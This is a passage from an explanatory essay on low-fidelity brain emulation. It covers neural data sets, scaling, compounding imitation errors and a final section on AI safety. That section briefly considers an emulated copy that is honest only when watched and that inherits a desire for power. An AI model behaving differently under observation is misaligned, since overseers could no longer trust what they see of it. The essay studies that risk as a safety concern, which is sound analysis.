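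Experiments on animals give some support. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three tasks with common components. The same patterns of neural activity carried the relevant information in more than one task, and the monkeys' brains used these patterns differently in each task. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* describes macaques that copied pictures on a touchscreen by combining strokes they had already learned into new sequences. The researchers found a neural code for the strokes in the ventral premotor cortex, part of the frontal lobe.

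However, a part may be visible in recordings only while the animal is using it. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports a shared pattern for holding a sound in memory, which was missing when the animals had no task to do. Recordings of people who only watch and listen may lack some of the parts they use when they act. The experimenters also designed the monkeys' tasks to have components in common, and everyday activities may share fewer components.

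### How well some tasks predict others

The Multi-Domain Task Battery contains fMRI scans of 24 people who switched tasks every 35 seconds. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* (Walters, King and colleagues, 2022) used 44 of its conditions, including finger tapping, mental rotation and watching films. Experts described each condition by 36 features, such as whether it involved recognising words or keeping something in mind. For each person, the team fitted a model to 42 conditions and predicted the maps of brain activity for the other two, then repeated this for every pair.

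The predicted and real maps had an average correlation of 0.69, not far below the noise ceiling of about 0.80. But the correlation was still 0.54 when the team shuffled the descriptions between tasks, because a model can do fairly well by always predicting something close to the average map. A more demanding test was to match both predicted maps to the right tasks, which the models did 65% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

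The models succeeded 60% of the time with only the 12 features for perception and movement, and 40% of the time with only the 24 for higher mental functions. Most of the success therefore came from what people saw, heard and pressed. That is discouraging for an emulation, because a polite refusal and a betrayal can involve much the same sights and movements. The models also did better when the 42 tasks included a close variant of the missing one. The experiment used many tasks to predict a few, whereas an emulation has to use a few to predict many.

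Nakai and Nishimoto (2020), in *Quantitative models reveal the organization of diverse cognitive functions in the brain*, found better evidence that what a model learns about higher functions transfers to new tasks. They scanned six people doing 103 short tasks, trained a model on about 80% of the tasks, and used it to predict brain activity during the rest. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.32, and it fell only to 0.29 when they removed the direct effects of sights, sounds and button presses.

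The model's description of each missing task came from the other five people's brain activity during that task, so the task was new only for the person whose activity the model was predicting. The result is still useful for copying an individual, because it suggests that many volunteers could cover the full range of tasks while the person to be copied does only a sample.

King, Shahshahani and colleagues (2023), in *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs*, used the same battery to predict activity in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, from activity in the cerebral cortex. They trained the model on one set of tasks and tested it on another, in which 18 of the 32 conditions were new. The model predicted about 45% of the repeatable variation in cerebellar activity. Because it received the cortex's real activity during the new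 tasks, the result is encouraging mainly for coverage of neurons. Relationships between brain regions seem stable enough across tasks to help fill in regions that nobody measured.

Other collections divide their recording hours in different ways. Pinho, Amadon and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Brain Charting, a high-resolution fMRI dataset for cognitive mapping*, began a project that repeatedly scans the same few people on a growing list of tasks. *Individual Brain Charting dataset extension, third release* (Pinho, Richard and colleagues, 2024) added films. The sitcom recordings in the Algonauts competition come from Courtois NeuroMod. The figures for the first three rows below come from *A hierarchical Bayesian brain parcellation framework for fusion of functional imaging datasets*, and d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the film recordings.

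| Data set | People | Hours per person | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Task Battery | 24 | 5.3 | 47 conditions |
| Nakai and Nishimoto | 6 | 2.7 | 103 tasks |
| Individual Brain Charting | 12 | 13.7 | 208 conditions |
| Courtois NeuroMod films | 6 | More than 80 | Watched six seasons of *Friends* and four films |

The three multi-task collections average between one and a half and seven minutes of recording per person for each condition. That is enough to map which regions are active, but it provides little information for modelling how someone's choices develop over a long negotiation. The film recordings cover far more hours per person, but nearly all of them are spent on one activity.

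### How much data exists and what more would cost

Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in public archives in 2024. That is about a tenth of the million hours that Mineault had equated with a trillion tokens. The most common recordings come from electrodes in epilepsy patients, whom hospitals often monitor continuously for a week. Recordings of single neurons in animals totalled 3.3 million neuron-hours, equivalent to recording a million neurons for 3.3 hours. Ten data sets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, made up more than 94% of that total. A network trained on all these single-neuron recordings would therefore learn mainly from the tasks that a few laboratories chose for a few animals.

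Human scans have since become easier to use. Barbano, Marraffini and Wassermann (2026), in *Open-fMIND*, counted 1,066 fMRI data sets in the public archive OpenNeuro, with 45,067 participants and 1,913 task labels. They have processed 322 of these uniformly, covering 11,379 people and 429 labels. The download page, cbarbano's *open-fmind*, lists 6,044 hours in total, or about 32 minutes per person.

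Of these people, 85% have only one session in the release. There are fewer distinct tasks than labels, since two laboratories can use different names for the same task. Barbano and colleagues also left out behavioural scores because the original studies record them in incompatible ways. The release could help train a model of the typical brain, but building an emulation also requires data on what people did.

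Researchers can record more and more neurons at once, but this doesn't by itself widen the range of situations recorded. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. If this continues, recordings of 10,000 neurons with electrodes will be commonplace by 2035, and imaging will reach ten million. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, describe a probe that can record from four times as many sites at once as the previous model. They tested it in more than 20 brain regions of mice, but all the mice were doing one kind of task, a trained sequence of licks.

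More data also brings diminishing returns. Several studies have found log-linear scaling, as in TRIBE v2's results, which means that each doubling of the data adds about the same amount to the score. If each doubling adds 0.02 to a correlation, an improvement of 0.10 takes five doublings, or 32 times as much data. A project with 14,000 hours would need 448,000, at 32 times the cost if the price per hour stayed the same. If instruments became cheaper, a laboratory with a fixed budget could still make steady progress, but only as fast as it could keep doubling its data.

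The outlook is worse if scores approach a ceiling. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) fits the curve S = E − A F^(−α), where S is the score, F is the number of recorded responses, and E is the score with unlimited data. A and α set how large the shortfall from E is and how fast it shrinks as F grows. If α is 0.3, each doubling of F removes about a fifth of the remaining shortfall, so the gains keep getting smaller.

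One study suggests that scans could partly make up for a shortage of implants. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning a language model on fMRI improved its predictions of signals from electrodes on the brain's surface. The improvement grew with the logarithm of the number of stories people had heard in the scanner.

The variety of data may matter more than the amount. *iBrain* (2026) increased its training data from 500 to 7,160 hours of recordings from implanted electrodes. The share of variance explained rose from 88.2% to 91.4% on one benchmark and from 88.7% to 90.3% on another. Gains were smaller after 2,000 hours. The researchers suspect that recordings from the same subjects and sessions are repetitive, and that adding more people and tasks would help more than adding hours.

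In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 63,401 scans from more than 200 sources. With the same compute, using more data improved results on more of their tests than using a bigger model did. But they added more people from the same sources, not new tasks, and their tests were predictions of things like age, sex and diagnosis.

### What is hard to record at all

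Researchers can't obtain some recordings, however much money they have. Mineault and colleagues compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which can fail in rare but critical situations that barely appear in their training data. In a person's life, such situations include mortal danger, the death of someone close, a serious moral crisis and having power over other people.

Fear of death, grief, serious moral choices and power over others are hard to record for different reasons. An ethics board would not let researchers convince a volunteer that she was about to die. Researchers can't plan for a bereavement, and few people would want to spend the week after one in a scanner. In a made-up moral dilemma, the volunteer's choice harms nobody. A game in which one player can fine another five dollars is a poor substitute for running a prison, partly because power may change people over years.

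The equipment also limits what recordings can cover. Nakai and Nishimoto used 103 tasks, but none involved smell, speech or social interaction. They say their method applies to any task that people can perform in a scanner, which excludes activities such as fistfights and childbirth.

Researchers could plan ahead to record experiences that a study would otherwise capture only by luck. If, say, 5% of people lose a close relative each year, a five-year study of 100 people would include about 25 bereavements, and the team could arrange in advance for willing participants to come back afterwards. Epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes may be frightened, in pain or quarrelling with visitors during their week in hospital, and researchers could label those hours with the patients' consent. Studies could also recruit judges, surgeons and army officers.

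All of this would mostly improve a model of the typical mind. It might show how people in general change when they gain power, but Anna's recordings can't include her response to power she has never held. Her copy would have to rely there on what people have in common and on what her behaviour in smaller matters reveals. An emulation would also face situations that no human has experienced, such as learning that it is a copy.

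A mouse's range is easier to cover than a person's because its life is short and much less varied. Researchers can film nearly all of it, as the Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads group proposed. This is a better reason to start with mice than the lower cost, because if a model of a thoroughly recorded mouse failed, it would be hard to blame the failure on situations missing from the recordings.

### A snapshot of someone who keeps changing

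The usual training procedure fits a single set of weights to all the recorded sessions, even though the person's brain changes over that time. If Stanford spread each participant's 140 hours evenly over five years, it would record about half an hour a week. If Anna learned Portuguese in the third year, the weights would describe an average of Anna before and after she learned it.

Mineault and colleagues think that two to three hours of recording from one animal can be enough for a good model of neurons in its visual areas, if the model's shared core has already been trained on data from other animals. But they call such models "static snapshots" and expect that modelling learning, or a particular individual, will take more data, though they can't yet say how much.

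Engineers could let a model change by giving it a long history of its own experiences as input, or by adding a rule that adjusts its weights as it runs. In either case, the copy will learn as the person does only if the recordings show learning in progress. Recordings can easily miss this, as the mouse map shows. After the pattern began to favour the other side, the mice took five to ten trials to adjust, and a model could learn from those trials. But the mice had learned to use the wheel before these sessions, so the recordings don't show how a mouse acquires such a skill.

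Forgetting is even harder to record, because it can take months and leave no visible event. The Multi-Domain Task Battery offers a rough way to study slow change. Sixteen of its participants did the two sets of tasks a year apart, and the other eight did them two or three weeks apart. The sets share 14 conditions, so researchers could check whether people's brain responses to these differed more after the longer gap. With so few people, they would probably detect only large changes.

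### How to get the most from each hour

The best way to divide a fixed number of recording hours among people depends on the goal. For studies that link brain scans to people's traits, *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* found that about 30 minutes per person was cost-effective, which favours scanning many people briefly. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) cites a study of decoding pictures from brain signals in which the amount of data per person seemed to matter more than the number of people. Copying an individual requires both data from many people and a large amount of data per person.

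Recording ordinary life is an inefficient way to cover tasks. A situation that takes up one moment in 10,000 would get about five of Anna's 50,400 trials, while watching television might get thousands. If researchers instead chose 1,000 different situations and gave them equal time, each would get about 50.

An emulation project could use cheap behavioural experiments to choose which situations to record. Before the scans described in *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data*, researchers gave people 36 tasks outside the scanner. A search program then picked the smaller set of tasks whose results best reconstructed the results of all 36. An emulation project could start with hundreds of tasks, but this method can only find the tasks that best represent those on the original list.

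Mixing the features of a situation in many combinations would also save time. Researchers usually repeat the same trial to average out noise, but in the ten-feature example, each value of a feature appears in about 10,000 of the 50,400 trials even if no trial is repeated. If few features interact, the noise averages out across different situations. The team would need exact repeats only in a small test set, to estimate the noise ceiling.

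After each round of recording, researchers could train several models and then record the person in situations where the models' predictions differ most. The Stanford project already plans to use its results to guide later experiments. It would make sense to keep perhaps a fifth of each person's recording hours for return visits, some at regular intervals and some after important events.

The idea that varied tasks are more useful than repeated ones is still mostly a suspicion, because the scaling studies did not vary the number of tasks while holding the total hours fixed. Researchers could run a first test on existing scans, such as those from Individual Brain Charting. They could train one model on ten tasks and another on forty, using the same total number of minutes, and compare their predictions for tasks that were in neither training set.

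## What happens when the model runs on its own?

Most of the scores reported so far come from models that predict the next step from real recordings. If such a model wrongly predicts that Anna will turn left, the recording corrects it, and its next prediction starts from where she really is. An emulation has no recording to correct it. If Anna's copy wrongly turns left, it has to choose its next action from the left-hand corridor. If Anna never went down that corridor, the copy is more likely to make a second mistake than it was to make the first.

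A model that runs freely therefore creates its own distribution shift, even if its environment is exactly like the one in the recordings.

### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for behaviour cloning. Suppose that a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. In the situations that the demonstrator reached, the copy chooses a different action with an average probability of e. Then

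C(copy) ≤ C(demonstrator) + eT²

where C is the expected total cost of a run.

With e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the expected extra cost would be eT, or 0.1, if a mistake had no effect on later steps. The bound is 100, a thousand times as much.

In some tasks, mistakes really are that damaging. An average error rate of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, measured in the situations the demonstrator encountered, could mean a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards. If that mistake takes the copy somewhere the demonstrator never went, and it gets every step wrong from then on, a tenth of runs contain 1,000 mistakes each, an average of 100 per run. If the chance of a first mistake is instead 0.0001 at every step, the average is about 48, because a later mistake leaves fewer steps to get wrong.

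A thousand steps last less than 17 minutes at one decision a second, and only 20 seconds for a model that works in 20-millisecond steps. But the formula gives the worst case. Someone who drifts towards the edge of a path usually moves back, and a copy that has learned to do the same will do much better than the bound.

### Asking the demonstrator again

One remedy is to teach the copy what to do in the situations it reaches when it runs on its own. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers train a first copy on demonstrations and let it run. They then ask the demonstrator what to do in each situation the copy reached, add the answers to the training data, train a new copy on everything collected so far, and repeat. In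 tests on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger beat earlier methods.

If a copy has an error rate of e in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver who grabs the wheel after a swerve needs five steps to get back into the lane, u is 5. With the same e and T as before, the extra cost is then at most 5 × 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.5. If the swerve takes the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the old one.

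DAgger would be hard to use with a recorded person. A racing driver can look at a screenshot and say "steer left", but what Anna would do also depends on her state of mind. Suppose her copy has spent an hour in an argument that she would have left after five minutes. Researchers could ask her to imagine having argued for an hour, but what she says while calm may not be what she would do when furious. She also can't tell them what her neurons would be doing. To find out, they would have to record her brain while recreating the situation, perhaps in virtual reality, from the moment the copy went wrong.

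That could work for short episodes, but it soon becomes impractical for longer ones because the number of rounds DAgger's guarantee requires grows almost in proportion to the length of the task. Anna would also have to be alive and willing, so DAgger can't improve a copy made only from old recordings.

### When behaviour cloning avoids the problem

The eT² result gave behaviour cloning a reputation for being unsuited to long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it can avoid this growth without asking the demonstrator anything further. Their method scores a model by the log probability it gives to the demonstrator's actions, as the recipe for low-fidelity emulation does. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

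extra cost ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ) / n

- R is the highest possible total cost of a run.
- N is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner can choose from.
- n is the number of complete demonstrations.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails, which the user can set.

The length of the task, T, does not appear on the right-hand side. If the model can lose 1 point at every step, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². If only the final result counts, such as whether a parcel arrives, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the task's length.

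The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. Until the copy first departs from the demonstrator, the two follow the same path, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever is in control. The copy has more opportunities to go wrong in a longer run, but longer demonstrations also help the training procedure rule out bad policies. If the same policy is used at every step, the chance of a departure doesn't have to grow with T.

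A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. With N that large, the formula guarantees nothing until there are almost 90 million demonstrations. In practice, networks learn from far fewer, so the formula is more useful for showing how errors grow with T than for predicting their size.

Foster and colleagues also tested the idea by copying trained networks. Each copy had the same design as the network it imitated, so it could represent that network's policy. The copies did not get noticeably worse on longer runs when making a stick figure walk or playing an Atari game. They did get worse in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings of brackets need a more complicated policy.

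Nobody can arrange that for a brain, and the other assumptions are doubtful too.

| What the proof assumes | What a recorded person is like |
|---|---|
| One of the candidate policies is exactly the demonstrator's | No existing network is known to contain an exact copy of anyone's |
| The copy sees everything the demonstrator acts on | Instruments measure a small part of the brain's state |
| The learner shares what it learns across steps | This works less well if Anna changes during the recordings |
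| There are many demonstrations, each as long as the run | A copy that is to run for a year would need many recorded years |
| The demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation | People vary |

If none of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly, the error can again grow with the square of the run's length. Suppose the best candidate makes errors at a rate of e₀ per step, and the loss at each step can be as high as 1. For the simplest form of behaviour cloning, which just counts errors, the bound over T steps then has a term that grows as e₀T², and more data doesn't remove it. Foster and colleagues show that this growth doesn't occur if the best candidate is close to the demonstrator over entire runs, which is a much stricter requirement than being close at each step.

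Partial observation can also make Anna seem to choose at random, for example if she eats when hungry and refuses food when full but the instruments can't detect hunger. When a demonstrator chooses at random, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow as T², so a run ten times as long might need a hundred times as many. The growth is slower if no single action makes much difference to the total. Questioning the demonstrator, as DAgger does, cannot remove the T² growth in general, but it helps in some cases. For example, if the demonstrator's first move is too complicated to imitate, a copy that can ask questions may instead learn how to repair a bad first move.

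So the eT² formula alone doesn't show that long imitation must fail. But Foster and colleagues' theorem gives little assurance about copies of people, because almost none of its assumptions hold for a recorded person.

### Learning the wrong cause

A copy can also fail because it has learned to rely on the wrong part of its input. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this "causal confusion" in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). For example, a car may have a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on video from inside the car may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule does very well on held-out recordings, because braking lasts for many frames and the light is on in nearly all of them. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may never start braking for a pedestrian. If engineers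 cover the dashboard, the network learns to drive better despite having less information.

The pedestrian is visible to the network, unlike the causes that partial recordings miss, but the network has learned an easier way to predict the driver's actions.

Brain recordings contain many signals like the dashboard light. Activity in the brain's movement areas begins before a movement and continues during it, so a model that receives Anna's real activity can predict her movements without learning why she makes them. When the model runs on its own, it has to generate that activity itself. Past choices can mislead a model in the same way. This may be why Centaur could predict people's choices in a game well but adapted only weakly when it had to play the game itself.

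De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to have the learner consider several hypotheses about which inputs matter, then choose between them by trying them out or asking the expert. Neither method is possible with only a fixed set of recordings.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* reports a similar failure in models of a simulated zebrafish. An AI system wrote and improved models of 36 simulated neural units that respond to moving stripes. After training on three patterns of movement, each model ran on its own output for 256 steps, about a quarter of a second, while still receiving the true sensory input. On familiar patterns, the best unrestricted model's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods. It did far worse on a fourth, unfamiliar pattern, while the best model that used the list of connections kept much more of its accuracy.

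The researchers also ran the simulation's true equations without the sensory input. The equations scored worse than a forecast that repeated recent average activity, because the circuit falls silent without input, while the simulated fish was still watching stripes. A test that leaves out important inputs can therefore rank the correct model below a trivial one.

### Forecasting a living brain

The best test of longer forecasts on a real brain comes from a zebrafish larva. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons throughout the larva's brain for about two hours, taking an image every 0.9 seconds. The fish's head was fixed, but it could move its tail, and its attempts to swim controlled the moving patterns it saw. The session had nine visual conditions.

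A forecasting model receives either the last 4 images or the last 256 (almost four minutes of activity) and predicts the next 32 (about half a minute). Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and measured activity. The team trained the models on eight of the nine conditions and kept the ninth, TAXIS, for testing.

They compared the models with two simple baselines. One repeats each neuron's recent average. The other uses the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repetitions of the stimulus. Most models beat both when the team averaged results over the eight familiar conditions. But when the models had only 4 images of history, just 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline at the end of the half-minute. By then, a neuron's average response to the stimulus often predicted its activity better than a trained network did. Models with the longer history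 predicted better that far ahead, and most of them did about equally well.

On TAXIS, a model that worked directly on the video of the brain was the best at predicting one step ahead but had no advantage further ahead. Another model did badly because it relied on information about the stimulus, and the stimulus was new to it.

Most of these models forecast all 32 steps directly from the real recording rather than from their own earlier predictions, so errors don't compound. ZAPBench therefore measures how far ahead brain activity can be predicted, but not what would happen if a model ran freely. An emulation can't forecast this way, because it has to run indefinitely and respond to whatever happens.

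Later work has improved the forecasts a little. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a program that writes and tests its own forecasting code. According to *Aster* (2026), this program reduced the error one step ahead to 0.0176, about 3% lower than the 0.0182 of the best model designed by people. Nobody knows the noise ceiling for this recording, so it is unclear how much better a model could do.

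*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) does report a free run, in which a model trained to predict the next step from four seconds of real activity ran on its own predictions. The error grew more slowly than the number of steps, and the activity neither died out nor exploded. This is encouraging, but the slow growth is only limited evidence that the forecast is accurate. A neuron's activity has a limited range, so the error must level off eventually, even if the forecast no longer has anything to do with the fish. It would be useful to compare this error with the error from using an unrelated stretch of the same fish's recording as the forecast.

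*BrainVista* (2026) sets out a similar test in people, using fMRI. The model receives real scans up to a certain moment, then only its own predictions and the rest of the real film. The film helps keep the predictions close to the real scans, because it stays the same whatever the model predicts. In a conversation, however, what Anna's copy hears next would depend on what it had just said.

### The virtual rodent

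A simulated rat comes closer to a closed loop. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) tracked real rats' movements in three dimensions, then trained a network to make a realistic rat body perform the same movements in a physics simulator. The network receives the state of the virtual body and the real rat's next few postures, and outputs commands that move the joints.

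A stumble changes the body's position and affects every later movement, so errors could easily compound. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for staying close to the real rat's movements. Like DAgger, this has the advantage that the network practises in the positions its own movements lead to.

The team also had recordings from the real rats' motor cortex and sensorimotor striatum, a deeper region involved in controlling movement. The network's internal activity predicted these neurons better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did, although the network had not learned from neural recordings. That supports Yamins's view that there are few ways to solve the problems brains solve, but it also raises the question of how much the network would have gained from training on the recordings.

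The virtual rodent's input always includes what the real rat is about to do, so the model never has to choose whether to explore, eat or sleep. A full emulation would need another model to make those decisions, and that model's errors could still compound. An earlier virtual rat, which Mineault and colleagues also describe, learned its behaviour from rewards instead, but it wasn't meant to copy a particular rat.

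### Weather and climate

Chaos limits how long even an excellent copy can match the original. Suppose the difference between an animal's brain and its copy doubles every tenth of a second. An initial error of a thousandth of the normal range would grow as large as the range itself after ten doublings, or one second. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would extend the match by only one more second. Small errors in the simulated surroundings have the same effect.

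Scoring long forecasts against the real recording can favour the worse model. Imagine a neuron that is active 20% of the time, at random moments, with activity recorded as 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. A model that predicts permanent silence has a mean absolute error of 0.2. A model that is also active 20% of the time, but at different random moments, has an error of 0.32, even though it matches how often the neuron is active. A recording from another living fish would also score worse than permanent silence, for the same reason.

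This is the reason for comparing the "neural climate" over long periods. Besides the share of time spent in each state, researchers can check how long activity persists and how strong its rhythms are. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest adding measures like these to ZAPBench. Mineault and colleagues also point to measures from image generation that account for both quality and variety, so a virtual mouse that only groomed would not score well, however realistic its grooming.

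No two weeks of Anna's life are the same, so researchers could measure how much her real weeks differ from each other and check whether the copy's weeks differ from hers by more than that. They should also compare the copy's first week with its twentieth, since a slow drift might not show up in any single week.

A climate comparison alone is still too easy to pass. A program that replayed old recordings in random order would have nearly perfect statistics, but it wouldn't respond if someone spoke to it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want tests of emulations to include a body and responses to controlled disturbances. For instance, researchers might move a mouse's water spout and compare the range of reactions among many real mice with the range across many runs of the model.

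The embodied Turing test can do this too if the judge is allowed to interfere. The length of the test matters as well, because a virtual mouse that looks convincing for ten seconds may be walking into a wall after ten minutes. The test would be more informative if judges watched for longer and longer and the results included how soon they could reliably pick out the copy.

### Knowing when to stop

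None of these tests can cover every situation a copy will meet, so it would help if the copy could detect when it hasn't learned how the person would behave, which is the dangerous kind of uncertainty. Other uncertainty is correct because people's choices vary. If Anna chooses tea on half of all mornings, a good copy should be unsure what she will drink tomorrow.

Engineers can try to separate the two by training several models on the same recordings. If every model gives tea a probability of 50%, Anna's choice probably does vary. If half the models put tea near 100% and the other half put coffee near 100%, the recordings don't contain enough information to predict her choice, and the copy should stop or ask for help. But models trained on the same data may have learned the same shortcut, such as relying on the brake light, and they will then agree even when they are all wrong.

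Researchers have done little to test such estimates on brain activity. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) compares twelve methods that forecast a range of possible outcomes, using spontaneous activity in the mouse cortex. Large models trained on other kinds of data did poorly, though one improved after the team tuned it on neural recordings. Even if a model's uncertainty estimates were accurate on familiar recordings, they might not be in new situations, where an emulation would need them most.

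*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those that predict well. At each step, it considers only the candidates with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability.

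| | Tea | Coffee | Ask Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 80% | 20% | – |
| Candidate 2 | 60% | 40% | – |
| Imitator | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The imitator would never ask Anna if both candidates gave tea and coffee 50% each, and would always ask her if one gave tea 100% and the other gave coffee 100%. As long as the true model of Anna is among the candidates, the imitator never chooses a given action on its own more often than she would choose it.

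Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability is also limited when the imitator is in charge. The imitator also asks the demonstrator questions less often over time. Unlike much earlier theory, the proof does not assume that the world restarts after a mistake, which matters for any model meant to live a life rather than play a game repeatedly.

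The guarantee depends on the true model being on the list from the start and never losing so much weight that the imitator ignores it. It also assumes that the demonstrator's choices depend only on a history the imitator shares, and perhaps some randomness. This assumption fails if Anna gets a phone call that her copy doesn't know about. The guarantee covers only what would be unlikely for Anna, so if she tends to lose her temper, her copy may too.

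Anna must also be available to answer. If a copy makes 1,000 decisions an hour and asks her about 1% of them, she would get ten questions an hour from one copy, but 10,000 from a thousand copies. A copy running a hundred times faster than a person would spend much of its time waiting for her. After her death, nobody could give the answers that the proof requires.

Finally, the full calculation is far too large to carry out with a realistic list of candidates. Engineers could use a handful of neural networks instead, but the proof would no longer apply, because there would be no reason to expect any of them to match Anna exactly.

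## What a low-fidelity emulation would be worth for AI safety

Supporters of low-fidelity emulation want a copy that keeps behaving like Anna because they expect such a copy to share her values. A system with roughly her values, whose mistakes people recognise, might be safer than an equally able AI whose goals nobody knows. Mineault and colleagues point out that it would only have to be safer than the AI people would otherwise build, not perfectly safe.

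### Bostrom's three reasons

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, gave three reasons to think emulation is a safer route to AGI than the alternatives. Mineault and colleagues summarise them and find a weakness in each. Bostrom was thinking of detailed, wiring-based emulations, and all three reasons weaken if the copy is only approximately human.

One reason is that people and an emulation should be able to reason about each other, since people have a lifetime's practice at guessing what others think and feel. Mineault and colleagues reply that this may fail if the emulation runs much faster than a person. People's intuitions might also mislead them about a low-fidelity copy, which could work quite differently from a person. In the online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), Anders Sandberg distinguished human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look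 and behave like people but work differently. He was fairly hopeful that researchers could tell them apart by checking whether a response has the same causes in the copy as in the brain. But low-fidelity training doesn't require the causes to match, and passive recordings often can't reveal them.

Bostrom also expected an emulation to inherit human values. Mineault and colleagues note that it might inherit aggression and a desire for power as well. A low-fidelity copy can learn a value only if that value leaves a trace in the recordings, and Anna knows in every session that researchers are watching. If she always plays fair in their games, she may be honest in general or only when watched, and the copy could learn either.

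The last reason is that emulation needs so much scanning and computing that people would see it coming and could prepare. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, says in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that emulations of simple animals would probably come first and serve as a warning. The low-fidelity route gives up much of this protection, because its main attraction is that it is cheap and uses existing machine-learning tools. Mineault and colleagues also worry that coarse simulations could speed up work on the next generation. A mouse twin would still give some warning, but a human model that ran on a few chips could be copied thousands of times within days.

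### Does brain data rule out the unsafe systems?

Mineault and colleagues' own argument is the one behind their embodied digital twin, that brain data and a body narrow the set of possible systems towards the safe ones. A simple formula shows what this requires:

P(safe | fits) = sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

- s is the share of all the candidate systems that are safe.
- p is the share of the safe systems that fit the recordings.
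- q is the share of the unsafe systems that fit them.

Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of the systems that fit the recordings, and 1% of the candidates are safe. If 90% of the safe candidates fit the recordings and only 1% of the unsafe ones do, the chance of getting a safe system rises to about 48%. But if the recordings rule out 99.9% of both kinds, the chance is still 1%, even though the recordings are very informative about the brain.

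The hardest unsafe systems to rule out are those that behave just like the volunteers in the laboratory but differently elsewhere. Brain data would help if it revealed the motives behind the behaviour. The small experiment on moral judgements found no consistent benefit from brain scans, though its models had learned little from the scans.

Mineault and colleagues list two optional constraints that might narrow the set further. One is the wiring and the limits a small genome places on it. The other is a causal model of brain activity. A project that relies on passive recordings has neither.

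Participants in the 2023 dialogue also discussed training a large network to predict brain activity instead of words. The researcher known as davidad, whose plan for wiring-based uploading was the dialogue's main subject, thought this would be slightly better than training on words because neural activity reveals more about the processes that generate behaviour, but still saw a serious risk that the network would generalise wrongly. With a detailed enough physical map, researchers could instead work out what the brain would do from its parts. Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, worried that the network would become powerful without being aligned. According to Rao, the high-fidelity group at the 2024 workshop also considered its own route safer than the low-fidelity one.

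### Two ways for a copy to go wrong

Suppose a hospital lets Anna's copy decide which patients to treat first, and after a month it starts to favour those who complain the loudest. The copy may have stopped resembling Anna, who would have treated the sickest first, or it may still resemble her closely, because she would have given in to the complaints too.

These failures need different remedies. More recordings and better training can make the copy more like Anna, but this doesn't help if Anna is the problem. For any given situation,

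chance that the copy does serious harm ≤ h + d

Here h is the chance that Anna herself would do serious harm in that situation, and d is the largest difference between her and the copy in the probability of any outcome. If h is 0.5% and d is 2%, the copy's risk is at most 2.5%. A perfect copy would still have a risk of 0.5%. If 1,000 perfect copies each faced such a situation independently, the chance that at least one did serious harm would be over 99%. Unlike a thousand different people, the copies would also all have Anna's weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one would probably work on the others.

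Mineault and colleagues question whether humans are safe, since people wage war, favour those close to them and are easy to manipulate. They note that copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would not guarantee safety, because even identical twins can live very different lives. They recommend copying selected traits instead, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to understand other minds. This is hard to do with a low-fidelity model, because one network learns whatever helps it predict the recordings, including Anna's temper and prejudices. Engineers could try to train these out afterwards, but then they could no longer check the result by comparing it with Anna.

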